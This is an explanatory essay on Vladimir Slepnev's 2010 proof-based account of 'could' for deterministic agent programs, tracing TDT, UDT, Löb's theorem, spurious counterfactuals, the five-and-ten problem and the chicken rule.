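# "What a reduction of 'could' could look like": Vladimir Slepnev's proof-based counterfactuals

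## What "could" means for a deterministic agent: the question before August 2010

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among actions, and nearly every version has the agent compare what would happen if it took each one. When the agent does not take action A, the statement "if it did A, the result would be U" is a counterfactual. Proof-based counterfactuals are an attempt to give such statements an exact meaning for an agent that is a computer program. Roughly, the statement counts as established when there is a formal proof that the action implies the payoff. Vladimir Slepnev, writing as cousin_it, proposed the idea in August 2010 on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI.

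A deterministic program with a fixed input returns the same output every time. Suppose a program must return either 1 or 2, and its code settles that it returns 2. Then "it returns 1" is false in the way that "7 is even" is false, and "it could have returned 1" seems false too. Yet a good program would have chosen 2 by comparing it with 1. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) identify two difficulties: saying which actions a decision procedure "could have taken", and saying what the world would look like if a deterministic part of it did something it doesn't do. Their paper concentrates on the second.

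An agent with a sufficiently accurate description of a deterministic world can't compare its actions by the expected payoff given that it takes each one. As Soares and Fallenstein point out, such a description gives every untaken action probability zero, and probabilities conditional on an event of probability zero are undefined. They regard making the agent artificially unsure of what it will do as a partial remedy at best.

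### Yudkowsky's answer of June 2008

In *Possibility and Could-ness*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) analyzed "could" through the simplest planning programs. Such a planner takes a start state, a goal state and a set of actions that each turn one state into another, and looks for a chain of actions from start to goal. It can work forwards, keeping a growing collection of states to which it has found a route and labeling each one "reachable from START". Reachability passes along chains, so a driver who knows the way from San Jose to San Francisco, and from San Francisco to Berkeley, knows a way from San Jose to Berkeley. The actions themselves must carry the label from the outset, whether or not the planner will end up taking them, because otherwise the search would have nothing to build on.

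On this account, people use "could" to express the label that a search gives to reachable states. A human brain runs some such search, and a state with a known route to it feels reachable. Abstract reasoning can also rule out many states at once. For example, a colouring argument shows that dominoes cannot cover certain boards, so nobody has to try each arrangement. People who hear that the world is deterministic tend to treat it as a similar proof that every action but one is impossible. Yudkowsky thinks this confuses a label inside the search with a fact about the world. He would replace "I could achieve X" with "I could reach state X by taking action Y, if I wanted". In this sense, a man whose decision procedure will never select jumping off a cliff could still jump, even though it is impossible that he will hit the ground.

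A programmer also cannot skip the search and write a procedure that directly outputs the only action it can output, because finding out which action that is requires the comparison. In the comments under the essay, Yudkowsky said more bluntly that choosing does not require that it be physically possible to have chosen differently. One reader recognised this as classical compatibilism, the position that free choice and determinism can both hold. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that the procedure in a person's head may never list most of the things the person could do, so one ought to talk about its space of internal states instead. That seems fair about people, but it matters little for a program with two listed actions.

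The essay does not explain how the agent gets from an action to its consequence. It sketches a decision this way: suppose the output of this algorithm were A, then X would follow; suppose it were B, then Y would follow; Y ranks higher, so return B. A planner with a table of actions and results can look up each consequence. The table does not include the planner, so supposing an action the planner doesn't take contradicts nothing in it. In a world that contains the planner's own code, the output is a mathematical fact, and all but one of the suppositions contradict it. The essay gives no rule for drawing consequences from a supposition that contradicts such a fact.

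### Newcomb's problem and two theories from 2009

Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, shows why the missing rule matters. In the version in Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), a Predictor who has been right in a thousand earlier games offers a player two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds $1,000,000 if the Predictor expected the player to take B alone, and nothing if it expected the player to take both. The Predictor has already left when the player chooses between taking B alone and taking both boxes.

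Causal decision theory rates an action by what it physically brings about. It recommends taking both boxes, because the contents are already fixed and both boxes together hold $1,000 more than B alone, whether B is full ($1,001,000 against $1,000,000) or empty ($1,000 against $0). Evidential decision theory rates an action by how good the news of it would be. It recommends taking B alone, because the people who do that get $1,000,000. Yudkowsky observes that the two formulas differ only in the probabilities they assign to outcomes given an action. The disagreement is therefore about counterfactuals, which makes it awkward to settle, because nobody ever observes the result of the decision not made. Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb’s paradox teach us?*, used game theory to reach a related conclusion, that the two recommendations presuppose different probabilistic models of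 the situation.

Two-boxing still has defenders. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique of a theory Yudkowsky later developed with Nate Soares, considers a variant in which both boxes are transparent. Taking both boxes then guarantees the player $1,000 more than taking one. The critique holds that this is the rational choice, even though most people who take both leave with $1,000 and most who take one leave with a million. Yudkowsky wanted to get the million by following a theory that recommends taking one box.

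Suppose the Predictor runs an exact copy of the player's decision procedure. A causal theorist who imagines taking B alone while the prediction stays at "both" is then imagining one computation with two different outputs. Timeless decision theory (TDT), which Yudkowsky (2009) outlined that August in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, rules this out. Its starting example is a pair of calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to compute 123 × 456. Someone who knows exactly how each machine is set up may still not know the answer, but after seeing 56,088 on one display will expect it on the other. TDT therefore adds a node for the calculation's result to its causal diagram, and both displays depend on that node. The agent's decision gets a node of the same kind. To evaluate an action, the agent sets that node, and the change spreads to every copy, including the Predictor's.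 Taking B alone then yields $1,000,000, and taking both yields $1,000.

Yudkowsky admitted that he had no general way to draw these diagrams when programs depend on one another, or reason about one another without running each other exactly. The older puzzle also remains, because a timeless agent imagines a logically inconsistent world for every action except the one it will take. Yudkowsky defended this by saying that the agent does not yet know which worlds are inconsistent. He located "nearly all the confusion in Newcomblike problems" at this point.

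Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, dropped the diagram. His proposal, which later took the name updateless decision theory (UDT), starts with a decision algorithm S that has access to its own source code, receives an input X and must return an output Y. The world is a program P that calls S somewhere inside it. If S returns Y, then every program that calls S on that input receives Y, and any differently written program that always matches S returns Y too. For each possible Y the algorithm forms a probability distribution P_Y over the ways E in which the world program might run, and it returns the Y that maximises

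Σ P_Y(E) · U(E),

where U(E) is the utility of that run. The input X selects which output is at stake, but S does not explicitly revise its probabilities in the light of X.

Dai's first example was counterfactual mugging, in which a predictor called Omega tosses a coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The agent starts with $100. If Omega predicts reliably, an agent that pays ends with $0 on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050, and an agent that refuses ends with $100 either way. The heads outcome is easy to read from the code, which calls S and subtracts $100 if S pays. The tails outcome is harder because the code calls a prediction routine, and the agent has to work out that S's paying on heads would make that routine return "pays". Dai assigned this job to a "mathematical intuition"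 module that forms beliefs about the logical consequences of each output. UDT thus replaces "what would happen if I did Y?" with "what follows from S returning Y?", but Dai did not say how the module would answer the second question, and he called the handling of mathematical uncertainty an open problem.

### Implication, proof and Löb's theorem

Slepnev's 2010 program uses formal proof in place of Dai's module. Formal proof is the best-understood account of what follows from what, but it has some peculiarities.

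In formal logic, "if" is material implication, so "if P then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. When P is false, the statement is true whatever Q is. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the danger with a program that does nothing but return Refuse. "If this program returns Pay, its owner receives a million dollars" is true of it, and so is "if this program returns Pay, its owner receives nothing". Both can be proved. The proof of the first assumes that the program returns Pay, from which it follows that "it returns Pay, or the owner receives a million". The code shows that the program doesn't return Pay, so the owner must receive a million. The same argument works for any other sum. Someone asking the question in English wants to know what paying would have brought, and these proofs don't establish that.

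Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard formal system for whole numbers. It has symbols for zero, "the next number after", addition and multiplication, as well as a few axioms and a principle of induction. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by fixed rules, so a machine can check it. The axioms for addition are x + 0 = x and x + next(y) = next(x + y). Since 1 is next(0), these axioms prove that 1 + 1 = 1 + next(0) = next(1 + 0) = next(1), which is 2.

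PA can also express statements about programs. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* explains that every computable function is represented by a formula in PA. If a program halts and returns 7, PA can prove an arithmetical statement saying so. Logicians also code formulas and proofs as numbers, and checking a proof is a computation. PA can therefore express "PA contains a proof of A", written Provable(A).

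A system is consistent if it never proves a contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness is the stronger property, since no contradiction is true. A system whose only axiom is 1 + 2 = 5, with no other rules for numbers, is consistent because nothing in it contradicts that axiom, but unsound because the axiom is false. Adding the axioms of PA makes the system inconsistent, so it proves every statement. Yudkowsky (2020), in *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem*, introduces mathematicians' trust in PA by noting that no one has yet seen it prove anything false.

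Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem of 1931 states that no consistent system of PA's strength proves its own consistency. Gödel's argument uses a sentence G that is provably equivalent to "PA does not prove G". If PA is consistent, it doesn't prove G, and PA can prove this implication. So if PA proved its own consistency, it would also prove that G has no proof. That is equivalent to G, so PA would prove G and be inconsistent. An inconsistent system proves everything, so a single unprovable statement is enough to show consistency. PA, if consistent, therefore never proves of any statement that PA fails to prove it. For example, it proves that 1 + 2 is not 5, but it does not prove "PA has no proof of 1 + 2 = 5".

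Martin Löb proved more generally in 1955 that if PA proves "if C is provable, then C", then PA proves C. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Anyone who trusts PA will accept "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true". Yudkowsky points out that a proof of that sentence in PA would yield a proof of the conjecture itself. Likewise, if PA could prove "if PA proves 1 + 2 = 5, then 1 + 2 = 5", it would prove the false equation 1 + 2 = 5.

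The proof uses three facts about PA. First, if PA proves A, it proves Provable(A). Second, PA proves that whenever "if A then B" and A are both provable, so is B. Third, PA proves that if A is provable, then Provable(A) is provable. The next step is to construct a sentence L that refers to its own provability, much as G does.

1. By construction, PA proves that L is equivalent to "if Provable(L), then C".
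2. Working inside PA, assume Provable(L). Then "if Provable(L), then C" is provable, and Provable(L) is provable as well. Hence C is provable.
3. By hypothesis PA proves "if Provable(C), then C". Together with step 2 this gives "if Provable(L), then C".
4. That statement is equivalent to L, so PA has now proved L, and therefore proves Provable(L).
5. Steps 3 and 4 give C.

Gödel's theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem. An exchange in the comments under *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research* shows this using 2 + 2 = 5. Because 2 + 2 = 5 is false, "2 + 2 = 5 is not provable" is equivalent to "if 2 + 2 = 5 is provable, then 2 + 2 = 5". If PA proved the first statement, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 2 + 2 = 5.

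Löb was answering a question the logician Leon Henkin asked in 1952 about a sentence that asserts its own provability. For such a sentence, "if it is provable, then it is true" holds by construction, so PA proves the sentence. A program can be in the same position. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes Patrick LaVictoire's explanation that Löb's theorem shows the basic self-reference involved when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the world. For example, a program might search through all the proofs of PA for a proof of "this program returns 1", and return 1 if it finds one. PA can prove from the code that if the statement has a proof, the program returns 1. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves that the program returns 1. The search eventually finds that proof, so the program returns 1.

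## The 2010 program that searches for proofs about its own actions

Slepnev first described his program in an email to the decision-theory-workshop group. In August 2010 he expanded it into a LessWrong post, *What a reduction of “could” could look like*. The set-up has two deterministic programs, world() and agent(). The world() program takes no input, calls agent() and returns a utility. The agent() program has access to the source code of both and returns a whole number that stands for an action. The programmer must write a single agent() that makes world() return as high a number as possible, for many different worlds, without knowing the code of world() in advance.

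For Newcomb's problem, let action 1 be taking box B alone and action 2 be taking both boxes. The world program, slightly rewritten, is:

```
def world():
    box_a = 1000
    box_b = 0 if agent() == 2 else 1000000
    return box_b + (box_a if agent() == 2 else 0)
```

The call to agent() in the box_b line represents the Predictor's prediction, and the call in the last line represents the player's choice. Both calls run the same code, so the prediction is always right.

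### How agent() picks an action

The program agent() works as follows.

1. Go through every formal proof up to some fixed maximum length.
2. Whenever a proof ends in a statement of the form "agent()==A implies world()==U", record the pair (A, U).
3. When the search is over, return the A that belongs to the largest U.

"Implies" means material implication, and PA can serve as the proof system. The program always halts because of the length limit. One commenter worried that two copies in the same world would call each other forever, but the program only proves things about the code and never runs it. If the search finds no pair, agent() needs a default, such as returning zero.

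In Newcomb's problem, the useful proofs are short. If agent()==1, both tests for 2 fail, so box_b is 1,000,000, the last line adds nothing, and world()==1000000. If agent()==2, box_b is 0, the last line adds 1,000, and world()==1000. Neither proof uses the source code of agent(). If these are the only pairs the search finds, the program returns 1 and world() returns 1,000,000.

It isn't obvious that they are the only pairs. If agent() returns 1, then "agent()==2 implies world()==5000000" is true, because agent() doesn't return 2. If the search found a proof of that, the program would take both boxes and get $1,000. Slepnev called the reason this doesn't happen "very weird" and advised people to read his explanation more than once.

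Suppose the search found proofs of two different utilities for action 2. A program can't return two different numbers, so PA would have refuted agent()==2. From that refutation, a few more lines prove "agent()==2 implies world()==U" for any U, including one larger than every utility proved for action 1, so agent() would return 2. But PA can prove what any halting program returns, so it would also prove agent()==2, which would make it inconsistent. As long as PA is consistent, the search does not find two utilities for the same action. The short proofs above already give one utility for each action, so the search does not also find a proof of $5,000,000.

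The same facts about PA guarantee that the implication the program acts on is true. When agent() returns 1, PA can prove that it does, and can also prove what world() returns. A proof of any other utility for action 1 would contradict this. The "if" part of the implication is also true, because the program returns that action. Slepnev described most of the other theorems as resting on false premises. A commenter called torekp objected, more precisely, that they only have false antecedents, since the agent proves "if agent()==2, then ..." without asserting agent()==2.

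The two correct implications are the only ones PA can prove within the length limit. A commenter who wrote out the consistency argument step by step concluded that they are the only provable ones, but PA can prove others with longer proofs. Because agent() returns 1, PA proves that it doesn't return 2, for example by tracing the entire search, and then proves every utility for action 2 as well. A proof that traces the search has to account for all the proofs the search examines, so it is far too long for the search to reach. The consistency argument has a small gap near the limit, because if a refutation of action 2 came within a line or two of it, the search would stop before it got to the absurdly high utilities.

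Another commenter asked why the agent can't go through this reasoning itself. It could establish that there are no further pairs, conclude that it will return 1, and so refute agent()==2. It could then prove that agent()==2 implies any payoff at all, which would break the method. The same commenter then realized that concluding "there are no further pairs" requires assuming that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove, by Gödel's second theorem, unless it is inconsistent. People who trust PA can therefore predict the program's choice with a short argument that the program cannot use.

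### What Slepnev claimed for it

Slepnev wrote that a deterministic algorithm "imagines" returning different answers, "chooses" the best one and never "notices" that the alternatives are contradictory, even with perfect information about itself and as much computing time as it wants. He added that all the scare quotes were intentional. He called this progress because he had started with deterministic programs and ended with a workable concept of "could". For agent() in Newcomb's problem, "it could take both boxes and would get $1,000" means that there is a proof, within the limit, that action 2 implies 1,000.

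Slepnev restricted the claim to an agent's counterfactuals about itself. If agent A reasoned about agent B in the same way, he warned, it would "fail miserably". This seems to be because A may well be able to prove what B does. A could then prove that B doing something else would have any consequence at all, and A's own choice of action could not prevent this. A commenter asked whether "our universe could have a green sky" was therefore meaningless. The reply was that the post only gives a way to apply "could" to oneself, and that someone might still find a way to apply it to the world.

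Slepnev claimed priority only for the formalisation. He wrote that it builds on Vladimir Nesov's idea of ambient control, which builds on Dai's UDT, which builds on Yudkowsky's TDT. When a commenter recognised Yudkowsky's solution to the problem of free will in the post, Slepnev agreed that one could see it as a formalisation of that solution, though he preferred not to discuss free will. The post closely resembles *Possibility and Could-ness*, where Yudkowsky explained "could" as a label that a search attaches to reachable states. Slepnev's program is a search that still works when the world contains the program itself.

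### Objections in the comments

One commenter suggested a more direct way to solve Newcomb's problem than proof search. The agent() program could replace each call to itself with 1, run world(), do the same for 2 and so on, and return whichever number scored best. Slepnev granted that for worlds like this his method adds "not much". Proof search helps when world() calls some other program, agent2(), that provably returns the same value as agent(), because substitution would miss the connection. He said he had wanted to show that perfect self-knowledge doesn't have to stop an agent from considering alternatives, and he called the method "completely impractical".

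The discussion of substitution also clarified an assumption in the post. Slepnev's method is only meant for worlds that depend on what agent() returns, not on its source code or how many steps it takes. He agreed that no agent() can do well in every world that depends on such details, since world() could always single out a particular program and penalise it. A commenter compared the intended kind of world to one that reads the number the agent has written on a sheet of paper and doesn't analyse the handwriting. Slepnev had a rough notion of a "fair" class of problems along these lines, which others later made precise.

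torekp's main complaint was that counterfactuals were never mysterious to begin with, because they follow from physical laws. By the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, doubling the temperature of a gas while keeping its volume and amount constant would double its pressure. Determinism supports that claim if anything. On this view, an agent could do whatever only its own rationality prevents it from doing.

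A commenter called Benja explained why this doesn't settle how to decide. Suppose physics is a function step(state) that returns the state of the world one instant later. We can take the state at the moment of decision, replace the agent with a version that has decided on X, and run the function forward. This gives each X a well-defined future, and Benja had once thought that decision-making approximates this calculation. But suppose Omega makes two identical copies of a person and has them play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The replacement changes only one copy, so defecting comes out ahead in the calculation, and both copies defect and do worse than if they had cooperated. Benja concluded that a decision theory needs "logical" counterfactuals about what would happen if a given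 computation returned something else, and read Slepnev's post as an answer to what such counterfactuals could mean.

torekp accepted the distinction but wanted the logical kind to supplement the physical kind, not replace it. People have no access to their own source code, so they commit no contradiction in supposing that they do A and then supposing that they do B. They also rarely have a proof of what either action would bring. Their knowledge of physical consequences is still knowledge, and they will go on needing it. That seems right about people. It doesn't help with the copies, though, where the physical calculation is perfectly well defined and gives a bad answer.

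Slepnev's program cooperates when world() visibly calls agent() for both players, because the only provable outcomes are mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Slightly asymmetric payoffs are much harder. A commenter offered an argument for two different programs, agent1() and agent2(). Suppose a short proof shows that one cooperates exactly when the other does. Then agent1() will prove that cooperating leads to mutual cooperation and defecting to mutual defection, so it will cooperate, and so will agent2(). Hence if the programs provably match, they do match. If PA could prove this implication, an argument like Löb's would show that both cooperate.

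Slepnev pointed out that PA can't get from "agent1() has found those two proofs" to "agent1() cooperates", because PA can't rule out that agent1() will also find a proof that defecting yields 42. The agent would again need to assume that its own proof system is consistent. An earlier program of Slepnev's avoided this problem by cooperating as soon as it could prove that both players' programs return the same action, but it didn't compare utilities. He doubted that any utility maximiser could handle games in general. If one could, letting it play against itself would yield a single "fair" solution to every bargaining problem, and the game theory literature made him think such a solution very unlikely.

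One commenter tried to formalise the whole decision in logic, with A as the action and W as the utility. The system specified the two possible actions and their payoffs, and added an axiom of utility maximisation: if A=a implies W=w, A=b implies W=v, and w is greater than v, then A is not b. In Newcomb's problem, this proves that A is not 2, and therefore that A=1. But since A is not 2, "A=2 implies W=1,000,000,000" is also provable. Because a billion is more than the million from A=1, the axiom then implies that A is not 1, so the system is inconsistent.

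According to the reply that exposed this contradiction, avoiding it requires keeping the rule that turns proofs into actions outside the theory in which the agent looks for proofs. An agent may know that it maximises utility, but it can't use that fact while working out how the outcome depends on its decision. The commenter's next version had the agent work out what the best possible agent would do and copy it. This seemed to avoid the contradiction, but the axioms still stated outright the payoff of each decision, which Slepnev's agent has to discover.

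The program also has no basis for choosing when it can't prove an exact utility. Somebody proposed letting the agent make an extra assumption X, so that it would look for proofs of "if X and agent()==A, then world()==U" and give less weight to longer assumptions. Slepnev noticed that X could be "false", which is very short and implies every utility.

### Nesov's constant programs

Nesov took up the case of the hidden copy in September 2010, in *Controlling Constant Programs*. A constant program has no parameters, so its code alone determines its output. In an ordinary control problem someone specifies which variables the controller can set and how the result depends on them. Here world() has no such variables. The calls to agent() may look like parameters, but one can replace each of them with the code of agent(), and then there is nothing left to vary. Nesov's example changes one call in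 Newcomb's problem:

```
def world2():
    box_a = 1000
    box_b = 0 if agent2() == 2 else 1000000
    return box_b + (box_a if agent() == 2 else 0)
```

The predictor agent2() always returns the same value as agent(), but its code may look completely different. An agent that treats only the visible call to agent() as under its control will hold agent2() fixed and, like a causal decision theorist, take both boxes. Because the prediction matches the choice, world2() then returns 1,000.

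A proof-searching agent has no reason to favour the visible call. If it can prove that agent2() and agent() return the same value, it can go on to prove

[agent()==1 ⇒ world2()==1000000] and [agent()==2 ⇒ world2()==1000],

and it takes box B alone. Without that lemma, it could prove only that action 1 leads to either 0 or 1,000,000. Nesov calls the combined statement a moral argument for action 1, meaning a statement whose proof justifies the agent in taking the action. One half of it must be vacuous, since the agent takes only one of the actions. The half about the chosen action isn't vacuous, so by choosing the action the agent also settles what world2() returns.

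Nesov therefore thinks that a problem statement shouldn't say how the outcome depends on the action, and that saying so can even be harmful. He gives a third version of the program that receives the agent's action as an explicit parameter while agent2() still makes the prediction. This version describes the same situation, but it can lead the agent to attend to the parameter and neglect the prediction. He proposes putting the agent back into the program, without marking where it was separated out, and letting it find all the dependencies by proof. In a comment under Slepnev's post, he went further and described a world that calls agent1() and agent2() while the agent's own code is a third program, agent3(). The agent's code doesn't appear in that world, but the agent can still control the world if it can prove that the three programs are equivalent.

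Nesov argues that the agent can control something whose value the code already fixes, because the agent usually can't work out that value. It usually can't work out whether "agent()==1" is true either, but it can make this statement true or false as it likes, so it also controls whatever follows from the statement. Nesov called this ambient control because the influence has no particular location, and part of the agent's task is to find out where in the world its decision makes a difference.

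Nesov treats the possible worlds of the untaken actions in the same way. An agent that takes box B alone also proves that taking both boxes implies world2()==1000. Since world2() returns 1,000,000, no world in which it returns 1,000 is logically possible. The agent can't prove this before it acts, so that world looks as coherent to it as the real one. The agent reconstructed that world from the code of the actual world, and the only utility anyone specified was the output of that code, so nobody had to include the world in the problem or assign it a value. The consistency argument guarantees that such a world will look coherent, but not that it is the one people would have in mind when they ask what taking both boxes would have brought. A commenter had already noticed this under Slepnev's post.

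In October 2010 Nesov generalised the construction from programs to definitions in a formal theory such as PA or set theory. One set of axioms defines a constant A, the actual action, and another defines a constant U, the actual utility. The agent looks for proofs of statements of the form "A=X implies U=Y". Nesov called the definition of U the agent's preference, and it no longer has to be a runnable program.

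## Proofs that mislead the agent, and the chicken rule, 2010 to 2012

The first commenter on *What a reduction of “could” could look like* warned that Slepnev's argument guarantees the outcome only for the action the agent takes. If the search finds proofs of "agent()==1 implies world()==5" and "agent()==2 implies world()==1000", the program returns 2 and gets 1,000, but the argument doesn't show that returning 1 would have brought 5. The commenter thought this would harm Slepnev's own program only in worlds so complicated that the proofs get too long, but that it could ruin an agent that gets its mathematical beliefs in some other way.

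The commenter's example was a world that returns 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for anything else. The agent uses a function that assigns probabilities to logical statements, and then maximises expected utility. The function gives 99% to "agent()==1 implies world()==1" and 99% to "agent()==2 implies world()==5", so the agent returns 2 and gets 5. Both statements are then true, the first because the agent doesn't return 1 and the second because it describes what happened. The function would therefore pass a test the commenter had once hoped to use, which was to grade such functions by how much probability they give to false statements.

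Someone replied that Dai's "mathematical intuition" module could then be both completely truthful and evil. Another participant had already given up on the module, because proving that it works would require far too many assumptions about its good behaviour.

A spurious counterfactual is a provable statement "if I did A, I would get U" that is true only because the agent does not do A. The LessWrong entry *Spurious Counterfactuals* describes these as valuations that are too low. The agent doesn't take an action it has valued too low, so the "if" part is false and the whole statement is true. Valuations that are too high are less of a worry. If the agent took an action because of one, the statement would be false, and a sound system can't prove false statements. In March 2012 Slepnev credited Benja Fallenstein, later a co-author of *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, with first pointing out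 that spurious proofs are a problem for UDT.

### The five-and-ten problem

In the standard example, an agent chooses between $5 and $10. The LessWrong wiki entry *5-and-10* gives an informal version, in which the agent supposes that it will choose the $5. It knows that it optimises for money, so it infers that $5 must be more than $10, and it takes the $5. The entry also mentions a version for UDT-like theories, sometimes known as the heavy ghost problem.

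The informal reasoning is plainly bad, but an agent that uses formal proofs can end up with the $5 even if every step is valid. In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) set out a derivation for an agent that looks for one proved utility for each action, then takes the action with the higher utility. The world pays 5 for taking the $5 and 10 for taking the $10, and the agent has both its own code and the world's. Stars mark the steps that need extra knowledge.

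1. PA proves "if the agent takes $5, the utility is 5" from the code of the world, and it proves that this statement is provable.
2. (*) PA proves that the agent finds this proof.
3. Now assume, inside PA, that "the agent takes $5" is provable. Then "the agent does not take $10" is provable too.
4. A false "if" part makes an implication true, so "if the agent takes $10, the utility is 0" is also provable.
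5. (*) The agent finds that proof.
6. The agent now has the figure 5 for the $5 and the figure 0 for the $10, so it takes the $5.
7. Steps 3 to 6 show, within PA, that if "the agent takes $5" is provable, then the agent takes $5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent takes $5. If PA is sound, it does.

Each starred step goes from "there is a proof" to "the agent will find it", which requires PA to prove a good deal about the search order. In step 5, for example, PA has to prove that the agent would find a proof giving the $10 a utility of 0 before any proof giving it another utility. Benson-Tilsen points out that the starred steps can't always be provable in PA. If they were, the same derivation with the two sums exchanged would prove that the agent takes $10, and PA would contradict itself. The five-and-ten problem is therefore a danger for some search orders, but it doesn't follow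 for every agent that looks for proofs.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) applies Löb's theorem to the statement P, "if the agent takes $5 it gets 5, and if it takes $10 it gets 0". An agent that acts on a proof of P takes the $5. The first half of P is then true because the agent gets 5, and the second half is vacuously true because the agent doesn't take the $10. So a proof of P would make P true, and if PA can prove this, then by Löb's theorem PA also proves P.

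Whether a spurious proof misleads an agent depends on when the agent stops searching. An agent that acts on the first utility it finds for each action can take the $5, because it stops before reaching the genuine proof that the $10 is worth 10. Slepnev's 2010 program keeps searching up to its length limit and then picks the action with the largest utility it has found. If the genuine proof is within the limit, the program finds the 10, and a proof of 0 for the same action doesn't affect its choice. The program can only go wrong here if the genuine proof is longer than the limit, and then it would take the $5 even without a spurious proof, because it would have found no good utility for the $10.

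Slepnev was unhappy with a generous limit as a solution because the limit is a "magic constant" that nobody can derive from the world program alone. An agent without a limit must choose when to stop searching, so it can be misled by whichever proof it finds first.

### Slepnev's example of March 2012

Nesov and the LessWrong user orthonormal asked for a formal version of Fallenstein's worry. Slepnev gave one in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*. His agent receives a proof from outside and checks it. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. Otherwise, it works out what to do itself.

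His first attempt handed the agent a fixed proof P about what agent(P) returns. This can't work, because P would have to be long enough to contain statements about itself. He therefore had a program Q produce the proof. Slightly rewritten, the set-up is:

```
def world():
    return 5 if agent(Q()) == 1 else 10

def agent(P):
    if P validly proves, for some a and u, both
        "agent(Q()) == a implies world() == u" and
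        "agent(Q()) != a implies world() <= u":
            return a
    # otherwise choose by other means
```

Action 1 is worth 5 and any other action is worth 10. Let X be the statement that action 1 gives 5 and that not taking action 1 gives at most 5. The program Q goes through all possible proofs until it finds a proof of X, then returns that proof. X and Q refer to each other, which is possible through quining, the standard trick for letting a program refer to its own code.

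Suppose X is provable. Then Q finds a proof and gives it to the agent, which checks it and returns 1, and world() returns 5. The first half of X is true because it describes this outcome, and the second half is true because its "if" part is false. The proof system can therefore verify from the code that X is true if it is provable, so X is provable by Löb's theorem. Q therefore finds a proof, and the agent gets 5 when it could have had 10.

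The agent checks every line it receives, and every line is correct. Slepnev concluded that a UDT agent can't rely on a proof searcher or mathematical intuition module just because it returns only valid arguments, since valid arguments can lead the agent to choose arbitrary actions. The searchers in his earlier posts avoided this problem because of how they were constructed.

Slepnev also described how the same failure could happen by accident, without a program like Q, which looks like sabotage because its only purpose is to find a proof of X. If the branch of world() that returns 10 contains a long computation, the natural proof that action 2 is best has to work through that computation and gets longer, while the spurious proof for action 1 can ignore the branch and stays about as short as before. A designer might innocently have the agent look first at actions that are likely to have short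 proofs, and the agent would then find the spurious proof first. If the slow branch returned 0 instead of 10, the same agent might take the right action because of a spurious proof.

### Objections to the argument

A comment on *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* attributes the problem to using the logical "if" in place of the counterfactual one. This is right about the derivation, since step 4 would fail for an "if" that required some connection between the action and the payoff. But such an "if" would still need a definition for cases where the agent's code already rules out the supposition. *Embedded Agency* calls the statements an agent needs here counterlogicals, because they concern logical impossibilities.

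A similar failure occurs without material implication. A reply in *usd1000 usd prize circular dependency of counterfactuals* notes that an evidential agent certain of taking the $5 has no defined expected value for taking the $10, because that action has probability zero. Adding some uncertainty doesn't reliably help. According to *Embedded Agency*, an agent that is 95% certain it faces a five-and-ten problem can still make the usual mistake within that 95%.

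Other critics reject the use of Löb's theorem. A commenter on *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* thought the theorem was about what systems can't prove, and didn't see how it could make an agent prove something false. The commenter also suspected that the set-up hid the $10 from the agent and let it assume that the alternative was worth nothing. Neither objection applies to the derivation above. The agent has the world's code, from which the correct figure for the $10 is provable. "If the agent takes $10, the utility is 0" is also true of an agent that takes the $5. The derivation contains no false statement, so checking proofs more carefully wouldn't help.

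One commenter on *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* suggests dropping the premise that the agent will do whatever it can prove it will do, because the premise makes any action a fixed point of the decision process, even one with a lower utility. That seems a sensible design goal, but it doesn't refute the argument, because an agent's program determines whether the premise holds. In Slepnev's example, the premise follows from the code. *Pitfalls with Proofs* makes a similar point in reply to a critic, that obeying such proofs is a feature of the vulnerable agent and not part of the definition of provability. An agent that generally obeys proofs about its own actions can be misled by spurious ones.

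### The chicken rule

Slepnev and Nesov had a remedy before Slepnev published his example. A more obvious approach was to define which counterfactuals are spurious and tell the agent to ignore them. A commenter on Slepnev's December 2011 post, *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, suggested discarding "if P then Q" when the shortest way to prove it is to refute P or to prove Q outright. Another idea was to trust only implications provable without looking at the agent's code. People on the decision theory mailing list had already considered both ideas. The problem with comparing proof lengths was that someone could change the formal system to make some proofs longer than others, and the criterion would run into Löbian traps.

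Another commenter suggested assuming that the agent acts at random with a tiny probability, so that no action is strictly impossible. For this to work as intended, copies of the agent would have to make the same random choices, which is not very realistic in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

The post avoids having to define "spurious". It gives both programs a halting oracle, an imagined device that determines whether any given program ever stops. The agent uses it only as a provability oracle for a formal system S, such as PA, by asking whether a search for a proof of a given statement would stop. The agent then proceeds as follows.

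1. If S proves that agent() does not return a, for some action a, return a at once.
2. Otherwise, find for each action a a utility u such that S proves "agent()==a implies world()==u". If some action has no such u, give up.
3. Return the action with the highest utility.

Slepnev called step 1 "playing chicken with the universe", and it became known as the chicken rule. If the agent finds a proof that it won't take an action, it takes that action. A sound system therefore contains no such proof, so the agent can't derive absurd payoffs from an impossible action.

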